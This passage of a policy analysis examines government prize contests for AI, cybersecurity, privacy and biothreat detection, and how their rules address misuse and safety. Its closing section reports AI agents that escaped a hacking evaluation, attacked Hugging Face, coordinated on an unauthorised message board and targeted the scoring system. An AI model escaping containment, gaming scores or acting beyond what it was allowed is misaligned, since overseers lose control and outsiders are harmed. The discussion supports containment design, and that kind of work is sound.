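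| South Korea's Dokpamo | AI Basic Act, with special safety duties from 10²⁶ operations | Independence, as pass or fail; safety, as part of one benchmark | Companies' own plans for safe AI, which experts judged on paper |
| GENIAC-PRIZE | Voluntary guidelines and a law without penalties | A separate prize for work on risks | Wide use of the winning safety methods |

Most of the enforceable conditions concern who controls the model. Some of these could help with safety, since a government can more easily inspect a company within its borders. The Korean ministry also wanted to ensure that the country could control how its models operate in any situation. But a country can fully control a model without knowing what it can do. National control also doesn't guarantee peaceful use. SK Telecom won credit in the Korean contest for supplying a model for defence, a use that the EU's first challenge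 would have ruled out.

### Did open release matter?

The first EU challenge almost certainly gave attackers nothing important. The Commission's call named Meta's Llama 2 as an example of the technology it wanted Europe to master, and anyone could already download a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, more than twice the contest's minimum. A new architecture may spread more useful knowledge than a model of that size. Lingua Custodia, now called Dragon LLM, has since designed one that needs less computing power and energy, according to the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*. But this efficiency benefits every user and is not specific to misuse.

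The Korean models are closer to the frontier but still clearly behind. Motif 3 scored 47 on the international index in August 2026, when the leading American models scored between 61 and 63. The ministry's 95% goal would have required more than 57. Motif said it had matched Chinese open-source models with fewer parameters. If so, anyone seeking a model to misuse could already download an equally good one.

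An overall score can hide strength in a dangerous area, though. Motif 3 did particularly well on Terminal-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, a skill hackers also need. Asia Economy reported that the government considered Motif's results in coding and agentic work on par with those of the global technology companies. The gap in hacking ability may therefore be smaller than the gap of 14 to 16 points on the index, but only a direct test could measure it.

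Trailing the frontier is also poor long-term protection. A model that trails adds little to what attackers can already get, but that doesn't make it harmless. If it is a year behind, it will eventually have whatever abilities made evaluators worry about the leading models a year earlier. In the EU's second challenge, the Commission wants a model that beats the best systems in the world and that anyone can download. The release will probably matter little if EUROPA falls short, but if it succeeds, the consortium will publish a model more capable than any that evaluators have examined, and the contest's published terms don't require testing it for dangerous abilities first.

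South Korea may soon face the same choice. After the second round, the ministry said it might stop dividing processors among several teams and concentrate on one model that could compete with the world's best. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry was considering how to combine Dokpamo with a project to develop "Mitos"-level AI, apparently a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If the ministry kept its current scoring, a model as good as Mythos at finding software flaws could win without earning any points for safety.

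## Contests that score safety or privacy

South Korea gave safety a few points out of 100 in its national model contest, and DARPA gave patches extra weight in a contest that also paid for finding flaws. Some governments have gone further and made protection the goal of the contest. The most thorough attempt was in 2022 and 2023, when the United States and Britain ran parallel contests for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without revealing its contents. After teams built their systems, the sponsors paid other teams to break them.

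### Learning from data that nobody can share

Banks and payment networks each see only part of a money-laundering scheme, but they cannot simply pool their records because they must protect their customers' data. Federated learning lets several organisations train one model together. Each trains it on its own records and shares only the resulting model changes, which a coordinator combines.

Those changes can still reveal something about the records behind them, and an attacker may also be able to learn about those records from the finished model. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore does not regard federated learning alone as a complete solution. Entrants had to add protection against both kinds of leak.

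NIST ran the American contest with the National Science Foundation. Teams could work on spotting suspicious payments, predicting a person's risk of infection in a pandemic, or both. SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, supplied invented transactions, and the University of Virginia supplied a simulated population of more than 7 million people. Because the data were artificial, attackers could try to extract secrets without exposing anyone, much as DARPA's special operating system had made attacks harmless in 2016.

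### Designs, working systems and paid attackers

In the first phase, teams wrote papers describing their designs. The two countries received 76 entries and gave 12 of them a total of $157,000, according to NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*. One British winner, a joint team from DeepMind and the privacy group OpenMined, declined the money.

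In the second phase, teams built working systems. NIST's official rules for the US contest, *PETs Prize Challenge* (2022), assigned privacy 35 of 100 points. Accuracy and efficiency were worth 20 each, and usability, adaptability and innovation shared the remaining 25. A system had to meet minimum standards for both privacy and accuracy before it could earn points for anything else. Without the accuracy minimum, a team could have scored well on privacy with a model that had learned nothing from the data and so could not reveal any of it.

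All the top American teams used differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation to hide any one person's contribution. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. One person's data can raise the chance of any result by at most about 11% when ε is 0.1, but can multiply it by as much as about 148 when ε is 5. A team can therefore correctly prove that a system is differentially private even if it protects people poorly. The proof also covers only the method on paper, and a programmer may make a mistake when coding it.

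The third phase tested the code. NIST offered attack teams $120,000 in total. Their first prize was $60,000, compared with $100,000 for the best system in each track. The attackers could not belong to a team they were testing, and they signed a nondisclosure agreement. They received some of the design papers about two months in advance and then had just over two weeks with the full source code. Each had to attack every system it was assigned, up to five, and explain any failures.

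Judges gave up to 40 points for how completely an attack broke or tested a system's privacy claims and up to 30 for how realistic it was. The remaining points went to attacks that worked on several systems or improved on known methods. Unlike the attackers in DARPA's 2016 contest, who also defended their own software, NIST's attackers only attacked, and had no reason to go easy on the systems they tested.

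Britain ran its contest in the same three phases. *Irish tech company Trūata wins first place* (Jacob, 2023) reports that Trūata won the £40,000 attack prize.

### What the attackers found

Under NIST's rules, the attack results counted toward the final scores. The British judges also based their decisions on the attacks and their own evaluation, according to UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*. But NIST keeps the judges' evaluations private, so outsiders cannot see how much the attack results changed any team's ranking.

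Qi, in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*, reports that four financial-crime systems and three pandemic systems went on to face the attacks. Each track had three main prizes, so a bad result could leave a financial-crime team without one. In the pandemic track, it could affect only which prize a team won, unless the judges withheld one.

A team from ETH Zurich won first prize for its attacks. In the financial-crime track, it tried to recover the flag that banks use to mark an account as normal or abnormal. It reported that its attacks had "near-perfect accuracy" and worked widely across systems. Visa Research, which built one of the systems, had observed that this flag was the only additional data field the banks held. If so, the attacks recovered most of what the systems were supposed to hide.

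The Zurich team reported that the pandemic systems were of little use because they did no better than models that each organisation could train alone, which would pose less risk to privacy. NIST's minimum standard for accuracy did not reveal this, because a system can be more accurate than guesswork and still give organisations no reason to share data.

Anthony Cardillo, a doctor working alone, placed second among the attackers. He considered the privacy techniques themselves "rock-solid" and looked for small mistakes in how the teams had programmed them. Judges who read only the design papers could not have found such mistakes.

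These summaries come from the attackers and do not identify which systems failed. The judges may have seen the attacks as less serious than the attackers did. NIST offered teams $20,000 each to publish their code, but invited only those whose systems had held up under attack. NIST's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge* links to published code from six of the seven American teams that won prizes for their systems, including all four in the financial-crime track. Either the Zurich attacks did not work on all of these systems, or the judges accepted systems that leaked the flag under some conditions. A bank could have found out which was true if the attack reports had been published alongside the code.

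### The Voice Cloning Challenge

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, held a much smaller contest on voice cloning, a threat that AI had made worse. A scammer can copy someone's voice from a short recording, then call their family to ask for money. In November 2023, the FTC invited ideas for preventing or detecting this, and awarded $35,000 in all.

The judges considered whether an idea was practical, whether it put the burden on companies instead of consumers, and whether it would still work as cloning improved and scammers tried to evade it.

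Three winners shared the money in April 2024. AI Detect proposed software to tell cloned voices from real ones. DeFake, from Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, adds small distortions to a recording so that the voice is hard to clone. OriginStory would confirm that a human was speaking at the moment of recording and mark the file to show it. The FTC also recognised Pindrop, a voice-security company, but gave it no money.

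The FTC's judges worked from written proposals, so they had to estimate how well each tool would resist evasion, whereas NIST had paid people to test this. This matters for a tool like DeFake because a scammer can try to filter out the distortions before cloning the voice. An attack phase could have tested whether this works, but even one $60,000 prize like NIST's would have cost more than the whole contest.

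A share of $35,000 also does little to turn a proposal into a product. Pindrop was already selling voice-fraud detection to businesses, so its later sales are not evidence that the contest worked. The other winners had to find customers, and the FTC had no purchasing programme to offer them.

### Detecting biological threats

In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened a larger contest, "Ready, Set…ID the Biothreat". DHS is looking for algorithms that search metagenomic data, the mixed genetic sequences of everything in an environmental sample, for signs of a dangerous organism. Existing methods mostly compare a sample with a library of known threats, which may not work for a pathogen designed on a computer.

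Eight finalists will receive up to $10,000 each, according to *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (Newsroom America, 2026). Up to three of them will then receive up to $75,000 and compete for a grand prize of up to $450,000. The last stage is a blinded validation, according to *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026). Entrants must explain their results and state how confident they are in them, since a false alarm could set off an emergency response.

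Like the cyber tools, a detector can also help attackers. Someone designing a pathogen could run the design through a copy of the winning algorithm and keep changing it until the algorithm no longer flagged it. The test results are sensitive too, because a list of the threats each finalist missed would show an attacker where the gaps are. A careful sponsor would want rules on who may see the test data, whether finalists may publish their methods and what happens to the record of missed threats.

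The terms DHS has publicised mainly cover eligibility and ownership. US citizens, businesses, universities and national laboratories may enter, and they keep any intellectual property they already had. The official listing, *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026), places the contest under the general prize statute and refers entrants to DHS for the complete rules. That statute does not require protection for sensitive biological data or results. Neither the listing nor the announcement of the finalists mentions such protection, so any that exists must come from the complete rules, separate agreements with the finalists or other law.

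Winners who keep control of their algorithms can choose whether to publish them. Keeping an algorithm unpublished would make it harder for an attacker to test the design, but ownership terms alone would not stop a winner from publishing. NIST's contest, by comparison, had explicit terms for both stages, with a nondisclosure agreement for the attackers and a separate payment for teams that released their code.

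### What a sponsor can measure

Privacy suited a contest unusually well. It has a mathematical definition, and the organisers knew the correct answers in their artificial data, so they could check whether an attacker had recovered a secret. But a failed attack showed only that those attackers had not succeeded in about two weeks.

The biothreat contest can measure some things just as well. DHS can hide a known organism in a sample and count how often each algorithm finds it or raises a false alarm. Detection of "unknown" threats is harder to score because the organisers can test only with examples they have thought of. An algorithm could pass every such test and still miss a pathogen built on a different principle.

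Protection against other risks is even harder to score. A sponsor cannot run a two-week trial to find out whether criminals will misuse a published model over the next five years, or whether a contest will make a rival state speed up its own AI development. If sponsors pay only for what they can score, teams will work on privacy leaks and detection rates and neglect those risks.

### Small purses and limited adoption

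The two countries' privacy contests had a combined pool of $1.6 million. The FTC's $35,000 and the DHS prize money bring the total to about $2.6 million over four years. By comparison, DARPA set aside $29.5 million for the AI Cyber Challenge, and the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for drone-swarm software.

Part of the gap reflects which agency is paying. CSET's *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission* lists a $650,000 contest from the National Institutes of Health for algorithms that detect Alzheimer's disease early. NIST's contest awarded a similar amount, $675,000, so civilian agencies may run small contests whatever the subject.

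NIST left $125,000 of the available $800,000 unspent, so more money would not necessarily have produced more winners. It had reserved $175,000 for systems that worked on both the financial and the pandemic problems, but the published results list no winner in that category. American teams submitted more than 50 design papers but only 11 complete systems. A larger prize might have persuaded more of them to take on the expense of building a system, though some probably stopped because the problem was too hard.

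Some evidence suggests that people used the results. After the privacy contests, NIST reported that companies were building some of the techniques into commercial products, while other techniques were not yet practical. But companies were using federated learning and differential privacy before the contests, so NIST's report does not show that any bank runs a winning system. NIST later interviewed several winners for *Scalability Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, which suggests that moving from a test with a few simulated banks to a real network was still a problem.

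Legal uncertainty was another obstacle. Before the contests began, the UK government cited a finding by the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, that regulatory uncertainty was holding back adoption. The sponsors therefore gave entrants access to financial and privacy regulators, whose advice may be more useful to a bank than a small gain in accuracy. Britain also awarded a special prize for showing compliance with the law.

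The contests' clearest legacy is in research. The British joint winner STARLIT shares its name with *Starlit* (2024), a paper on detecting fraud that cites the contests, and *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (2023) also uses SWIFT's artificial data. Detecting fraud without pooling data or losing accuracy remains an open problem. Scarlet Pets, the Rutgers University team that won the American financial-crime track, reported no significant loss of accuracy compared with pooling the data. *HybridFL* (2026) describes a different method that did lose some accuracy. On a SWIFT dataset, adding the banks' account information raised the detection score from 0.65 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect, but a model trained on pooled data did better.

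DHS may find it easier to get winning algorithms adopted because it can use them itself. Its *Hidden Signals Challenge* offered $300,000 in 2017 for ways to spot outbreaks from existing data. The runner-up later piloted its system with New York City's health department under a data-use agreement with the city. DHS now plans "large investments" in detecting biological threats and is considering new test sites in cities such as Austin, Miami and Seattle (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). A winner in 2027 could therefore already have a buyer, unlike the FTC's winners.

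## What the prizes sped up and what the conditions prevented

Most of these contests had at least one rule that could have reduced harm. The table lists the main rules, the risk each addressed and the evidence that it worked.

| Contest | Condition | Risk addressed | Enforced? | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA vehicle races, 2004–2007 | Emergency stops, chase crews, qualifying tests | Accidents at the event | Yes | Good: DARPA halted some vehicles before they crashed, though others collided |
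| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Time penalties for dangerous driving | Unsafe vehicles | Yes | Good for the situations on the course, which had no pedestrians |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Sealed network and special operating system | Escaping attacks | Yes | Strong: the attacks could not run on ordinary computers |
| Chinese hacking contests, from 2018 | Reporting flaws to the government first | Leaks, according to the government | By regulation | Doubtful: some flaws may have reached state hackers |
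| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | More points for patches than for finding flaws | Misuse | Yes | Partial: teams built patchers, but each system can still search for flaws |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Private reports of real flaws to maintainers | Misuse | Yes | Partial: some flaws stayed open for months |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Open-source release | Defenders without good tools | Yes | Thin: few figures on use by outsiders |
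| AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020 | None in the scoring | None | Not applicable | The winner relied on attacks that training rules forbid |
| Drone swarm contest, 2026 | Operators must know which vehicles they can still reach | Loss of control | Not known | No results yet |
| AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize | None aimed at misuse; winners publish their models | None | Publication, yes | Not applicable |
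| EU Frontier challenge, 2026 | Compliance with the AI Act | Serious risks from large models | Model not yet released | None yet |
| South Korea's national model contest | Safety questions within one benchmark | Harmful or unreliable answers | Scored | Weak: few points, and little difference between teams |
| US and British privacy contests, 2022–2023 | Privacy scoring and paid attackers | Data leaks | Yes | Good: attackers reported recovering data that systems should have hidden |

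Sponsors generally enforced the conditions they wrote. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, teams had to agree to publish their systems before they could accept semifinal prizes and enter the final, according to DARPA (2024). But even a perfectly enforced rule may not reduce any risk, and its value also depends on how much difference the contest made.

### Three tests of acceleration

A contest speeds up a capability's arrival by T₀ − T₁, where T₁ is when the capability arrived and T₀ is when it would have arrived without the contest. Nobody can observe T₀. The economics review *Innovation inducement prizes* treats estimating what would have happened without the prize as the fundamental problem in judging one. Three tests can narrow the range of plausible values for T₀.

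Three kinds of evidence help show how much a contest sped up progress. The first is how close others were. If someone who ignored the contest reached the same goal at time R, the contest cannot have brought the goal forward by more than R − T₁, where T₁ is when the goal was first reached. Second, if the winners' methods or people appear in later systems, the contest had some influence, though the same people might have done similar work anyway. Third, a slowdown after the contests stopped suggests that much of the effort depended on the prize. Continued progress is harder to interpret, because the prize may have been unnecessary or may have started work that companies then took over.

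DARPA's driverless vehicle races do best on these tests. Earlier robot cars had a person ready to take over, and nobody else seems to have been close to sending one across a desert alone. Google then hired the races' leading engineers and funded further work after the contests ended. But Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, notes that the prizes were only a small share of DARPA's research in this area, so they should not get all the credit.

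The Cyber Grand Challenge is the clearest case of a slowdown. Its winners had most of the underlying methods beforehand, and the Defense Department bought the winning system. The series then stopped, leaving what Zhang and colleagues call a "near-decade gap" before the AI Cyber Challenge, and users adopted the technology in pieces. The first contest probably sped up combining the methods into one system, but had little effect on the methods themselves. It also gave China a format for its own contests, which probably began earlier as a result.

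The AI Cyber Challenge had less effect. Ordinary tools could already find more than half of its planted flaws, and flaw discovery sped up after the final because commercial models improved. Some of the finalists' code is still part of Linux Foundation projects, so the contest had an influence, but probably a small one.

The winning company's work in the air combat tournament carried over to a real jet. DARPA had already planned the wider programme and kept paying for it, so the tournament's effect can't be separated from the programme's. The drone swarm contest has no published results to judge.

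Closed models that could not win the mathematics prize earned gold at the Olympiad before any published model did, so the prize did not bring forward the first gold medal. It may have helped open models reach gold sooner. South Korea's contest produced models that trailed the world's best, so it sped up AI development only within the country, if at all. The privacy contests built on methods that companies already used, but later research papers cite the contests and use their data, which suggests that they sped up research modestly.

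### What economists have measured

Few researchers have measured such effects directly. The research group Rethink Priorities, in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* (2022), found only one study that established that prizes offered in advance had a causal effect on patents. That study, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), examined English farm machinery.

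The Royal Agricultural Society of England held competitions at its annual shows from 1839 to 1939. Brunt and colleagues collected 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and compared them with a database of more than 900,000 British patents. Because the society announced its prizes a year ahead, the researchers could check whether entries and patents rose in the fields it had chosen.

In 1855 the society set up a three-year rotation, which ran from 1856 to 1872. It covered machines for tillage and drainage, then for growing and harvesting crops, then for preparing crops and animal feed. These years come close to an experiment, because invention in each field was unlikely to rise and fall on the same three-year cycle by chance. Without the rotation, a simple comparison could mislead, because the society might have picked fields where inventors were already busy.

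Brunt and colleagues modelled the expected number of entrants as proportional to e^(γm), where m is the number of medals on offer and γ measures how strongly medals attract entrants. Over the whole century, one more medal raised entries by about 12%, while doubling the prize money raised them by only 7%. A gold medal raised entries by 53% over the century and 144% during the rotation, but these two estimates became much less certain once the model also accounted for prize money.

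The effect on patents was weaker. Over the full century, Brunt and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. During the rotation, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. They also looked separately at patents whose owners had paid a £50 renewal fee, which suggests the invention was worth something. An extra medal was associated with 18% more of these, but this result also weakened when the model included prize money.

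A prize could raise the count in one field by drawing inventors away from another. Brunt and colleagues followed people who entered or patented repeatedly and found no sign that prizes made them switch fields. They could not rule out that some inventors delayed their work to match the show, or that others patented existing ideas because they were about to display them in public.

During the rotation, a gold medal was associated with 36% more renewed patents by inventors who never entered the competitions. Brunt and colleagues suggest that these inventors learned from the prizes which fields were promising. If so, a contest can speed up the work of people who never accept its rules and so aren't bound by its conditions of entry. China's copy of the Cyber Grand Challenge fits this pattern.

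Studies of modern prizes give better evidence that prizes attract effort than that they speed up innovation. Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, interviewed and surveyed teams during the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for practical cars that could exceed 100 miles per gallon or the equivalent. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and together spent far more than the purse. Three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many entrants said that winning did not greatly motivate them and that they wanted publicity, new markets or fun. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show when such cars would have appeared without the prize.

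Aerospace prizes drew similar spending. Kay used documents, questionnaires and interviews to compare DARPA's races with the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight and a NASA-backed contest for lunar landers. Scaled Composites spent about $30 million to win the $10 million Ansari prize, and Masten Space Systems spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million for its lander. In a later project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, Kay concluded that prizes can produce innovation that would not otherwise have happened. The effect was larger with bigger incentives, a wider technical gap and a goal that left more room for different approaches. This conclusion rests on a few cases, all in aerospace.

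Newer work has not filled the gap. Challenge Works (2026), which has run more than 100 prizes and has an interest in promoting them, says that only a limited number of studies have convincingly compared prizes with what would have happened without them. The economist Graff Zivin and a co-author ran a randomised software contest, but it compared ways of dividing the prize money. Paying only the winner did not reduce output on average, and it increased the output of people working in teams. This helps a sponsor who has already decided to hold a contest, but it doesn't show how much a contest speeds up the work.

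### A small purse in a rich field

The agricultural prizes were small too. On average, the prize money was about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, and manufacturers complained that it did not cover their costs. They entered anyway because the society's approval helped them sell. So an AI contest with a small prize may still have had an effect.

But AI companies have other ways to win customers and attention. The US National Academies expect a contest to have more effect when its goal is further from what the market already rewards. In 2004 few companies saw a market for a truck that could cross a desert without a driver, so DARPA's prize could change what people worked on. A $10 million mathematics fund could add little to the billions of dollars that companies were spending by 2023 on language models that could reason and write code.

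The spending figures from aerospace are also a poor guide to AI prizes. Rethink Priorities guesses that a large prize typically draws private money worth two to ten times its purse. Scaled Composites spent most of its $30 million building the spacecraft it needed to win. An AI team usually starts with a model that someone else paid to train and adds a little to it, as one entrant in the mathematics contest found. Counting the model's training cost as money drawn by the prize would make the prize look enormously effective, even though the developer would have trained the model anyway.

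Most of these prizes did little to advance the frontier, which weakens the case for conditions meant to slow it. The case is stronger where the government is the main buyer, as with drone swarms. That challenge offers $100 million in prizes, and winners also expect contracts that no ordinary customer could offer for software that directs armed vehicles. Some kinds of protection earn little in private markets, so a prize for better patches or privacy may change more than a prize of the same size for general ability.

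### Rules for the event, scoring and later use

The cases suggest that event rules prevented accidents during the competitions, scoring changed what teams built, and almost nothing governed later use of the technology. This pattern holds fairly well, with some useful exceptions.

The rules for the event have the best record. DARPA could stop a vehicle, and in 2016 it could ensure that an attack would work only on its own machines. But its pauses did not prevent every collision, and the special operating system that contained the attacks made the 2016 results less useful. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge, calls the 2016 test bed "a contrived computer architecture". The later contest used real programs and lost this protection, so a more realistic contest can be harder to contain.

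Scoring in the AI Cyber Challenge shaped when the finished systems submitted their work. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven finalists submitted proofs of flaws as soon as they could, because duplicates carried no accuracy penalty. Bad patches did reduce a team's accuracy, and the three teams whose systems could write a patch without first proving that the flaw existed held such patches back, though nobody had ordered them to. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain's waited until half the time had gone, and Lacrosse's submitted them 30 minutes before the deadline.

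Prize incentives can also work against safety, as the head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight showed. A safety score seems to work when a low one can keep a team from winning a prize, as the accuracy penalty kept Theori from second place. South Korea's competition offered too few safety points to have that effect.

The best scoring rules often borrowed an existing standard. DARPA used the California traffic code, and NIST could rely on a mathematical definition of privacy. The Automotive X Prize also required cars to meet safety and emissions standards, according to XPRIZE's *Deep Tech + Exploration*. A car that met those standards would still have met them after the contest, so this is a partial exception to the claim that contest rules end with the event. Such a requirement is harder to write for a general-purpose model because people agree less on what a safe one must do.

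Sponsors often change a contest's rules after it starts, although opponents of conditions say that sponsors must write the rules before they know what can go wrong. The Automotive X Prize began with one class of vehicles and one race, and its organisers later split it into two divisions and added two more races. DARPA dropped its rule that a team had to find a flaw before patching it, once the semifinal showed that the rule put good patchers at a disadvantage. Challenge Works warns that entrants may leave if the rules change too often. Still, a contest with several stages gives the sponsor a chance to correct a safety rule that isn't working.

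Rules on later use were rare. The clearest exception was the private reporting of real flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge, which protected people outside the contest. In the 2024 semifinal, teams found a flaw in the widely used database SQLite, and DARPA says it was disclosed under that project's own guidelines. DARPA's adoption fund also gave finalists a reason to keep repairing software after the main prizes. In the privacy contest, NIST offered to pay for publication only if a system had held up under attack.

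China's reporting rule also lasted beyond its contests, but it may have increased the danger by giving the state early access to flaws, so a condition that reaches further is not necessarily safer.

In most other cases, protection after the contest came from a government or company that controlled something the developer still needed. California controlled access to its roads, the US Air Force controlled its test aircraft, and the companies behind commercial language models could cut off a customer's access.

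### Why a clean record proves little

DARPA reported no injuries in the two desert races, but only 36 vehicles started, 13 in 2004 and 23 in 2005, which is too few to show that the risk was low. If each start carried the same independent risk p of injuring someone, the chance of seeing no injuries would be (1 − p)³⁶, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.08. The record is therefore compatible with a risk as high as one injury in every 12 or 13 starts, which would be unacceptable on a public road.

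It also can't show what the emergency stops contributed, because DARPA never ran the race without them. The desert was mostly empty, which alone may have prevented injuries. Near misses, such as the crashes that DARPA's pauses prevented in 2007, are better evidence, because observers could see both the danger and the rule that removed it. For the 2016 cyber contest, the best evidence is the design, which would have made an escaped attack harmless.

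The lack of reported attacks using the AI Cyber Challenge systems is weak evidence that nobody has misused them, weaker than a lack of reported accidents at a race. Referees watch a race, but a criminal may use a published tool for finding software flaws without anyone noticing.

### How one rule can protect and spread a capability

An open-source requirement can help attackers as well as defenders because both receive the same code. Sabin points out in *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security* that water systems, rural hospitals and local governments often lack the time, money and staff to protect themselves. Free tools could help these organizations catch up if they have someone to run the tools.

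Economists have traditionally counted such openness among the main advantages of prizes. Challenge Works summarises a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, in which prizes can beat patents because the sponsor can put the result in the public domain, where no monopolist can charge a high price for it. Wright also worried that competing teams would duplicate each other's work and hide their findings, which compulsory publication helps to correct. These arguments hold for tools with little potential for misuse, such as a better plough, but wider access to a dual-use tool also helps attackers, and helps them more the further the tool outperforms what they already have.

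The requirement also affects who competes. The leading companies kept their models private, so the mathematics prize paid people who were spreading the capability instead of those advancing it fastest. A sponsor worried about a race at the frontier might welcome that, but one worried about misuse might not.

The timing of publication also matters. NIST had attackers test the privacy systems before publication, while DARPA's finalists published their systems before maintainers had fixed all the real flaws those systems had found.

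## How future challenges could be designed

A sponsor can settle the timing of publication, and most of its other safety terms, before it announces a contest. It needs to answer two questions about the system it hopes to pay for. Could the system hurt anyone outside the contest if it escaped or someone copied it? Would it let people do harm they cannot already do with tools they can download? For a tool that speeds up patent examination, the answer to both is no. A tool that finds flaws in real software could hurt outsiders, and the danger it adds depends on how far it outperforms public tools.

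| Level | Typical contests | Added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Patent searches, school-level mathematics | None beyond ordinary law |
| Some potential for misuse | Finding and patching software flaws; language models well behind the frontier | Containment, incident reporting, evaluation before payment, time for defenders before release, some money held back for adoption |
| High potential for misuse | Software that directs weapons, tools for designing pathogens, a model meant to beat the world's best | All of these, with tougher outside testing and restricted release of the dangerous parts |

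Most government contests belong in the low-risk row, since only about a fifth of US federal contests in 2024 involved AI or cyber. A safety review of a patent tool would take up entrants' time without making anyone safer.

A sponsor may also misclassify a contest, since it writes the rules before anyone has built the winning system. It can allow for this by saying at the start which test results would trigger stricter terms in the next round, so that entrants can plan for the cost.

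### What each term would involve

| Term | Whom it binds | Main cost | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Every entrant, from the first test run | A sealed test site | The sponsor's technical staff, with outside testers |
| Evaluation before payment | Finalists | Testers' fees and a few weeks' delay | The sponsor, which still holds the money |
| Time for defenders before release | Finalists and the sponsor | Other defenders wait for the tools | The sponsor, which sets the release date |
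| Restricted release | Winners and approved users | Fewer people can study and improve the system | The sponsor, through a licence |
| Incident reporting | Every entrant, from registration | Keeping logs, and staff to read the reports | The sponsor, through audits and disqualification |
| Money held back for adoption | Winners | Winners wait for part of the prize | The sponsor, on evidence from users |

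Some failures in an evaluation before payment should cost a team the prize. For example, a sponsor has no reason to pay for a drone swarm that doesn't stop when ordered to. But a team should not lose money because its system can do something dangerous, since that would give the team a reason to hide the ability from testers. That result should instead determine who may have the system. Testers can judge the danger by running public tools on the same tasks for comparison, as Zhang and colleagues did after the AI Cyber Challenge. NIST's privacy contest offered its attackers $120,000 in total, which suggests what outside testing might cost.

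To give defenders time, the sponsor would keep the finalists' systems private until maintainers had fixed the real flaws those systems found, or until a deadline such as 90 days had passed. Without a deadline, one slow maintainer could delay the release for everyone. Meanwhile, the sponsor could lend the systems to hospitals, utilities and other defenders it had vetted.

The US government may soon have a channel for this. CGTN (2026) reports that an executive order told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a "clearinghouse" that works with companies to find and fix software flaws. Companies join voluntarily. The NSA also spies, which raises the familiar question of whether it will pass on everything it learns. Sponsors should also expect disputes over how long any delay should be. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports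 that a draft of the same order gave the government 90 days to examine powerful models before release. After industry objected, the president signed a version that allowed 30 days.

Restricted release means publishing the safer parts of a system and licensing the rest to approved users. For a hacking system, the sponsor might publish the part that checks patches and restrict the part that builds attacks. This won't always work, because the two parts may share most of their code. A licence lets the sponsor sue after a leak, but it cannot undo the leak. The sponsor has to put these terms in the challenge's original rules.

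Every team would keep logs and tell the sponsor within a day if its system reached a computer it should not have, or found something dangerous. A prompt report should not disqualify a team by itself, or teams will avoid reporting incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has a similar proposal for AI companies. They would log such incidents, and independent researchers would investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

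Holding back part of the prize only slightly reduces what entrants can expect to win. Suppose the sponsor withholds $800,000 of a $4 million prize until users have adopted the product, and the winner has a 75% chance of earning it. For a team with a 10% chance of winning, this lowers the expected prize by only $20,000. The delay may hurt a small company more than the risk of losing the withheld money. Users may also refuse a good product for reasons the winner cannot control, so the sponsor should pay for fixes that independent reviewers accept as well as those that users install.

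### Testing the isolation itself

AI agents that need real software and outside language models are much harder to contain than the machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

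Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI agents trying to get past a hacking evaluation kept coordinating after they had found the answers, and then targeted the scoring system. A prize contest contains the same kind of target because it ranks entries with an automatic score. A threat of disqualification, like DARPA's in 2025, may deter people, but an agent could break out of containment without its team intending it or knowing.

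Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. A sponsor that left a year between rounds, as DARPA did in the AI Cyber Challenge, would have to test the isolation of its contest environment before each round, using the strongest models then available. It could pay outside testers to try to make an agent reach a decoy server, and postpone the round if they succeeded. It should also keep the scoring system on machines that entries cannot reach, and have someone read the logs during the contest. OpenAI has said that its staff saw agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, two months before the attack.

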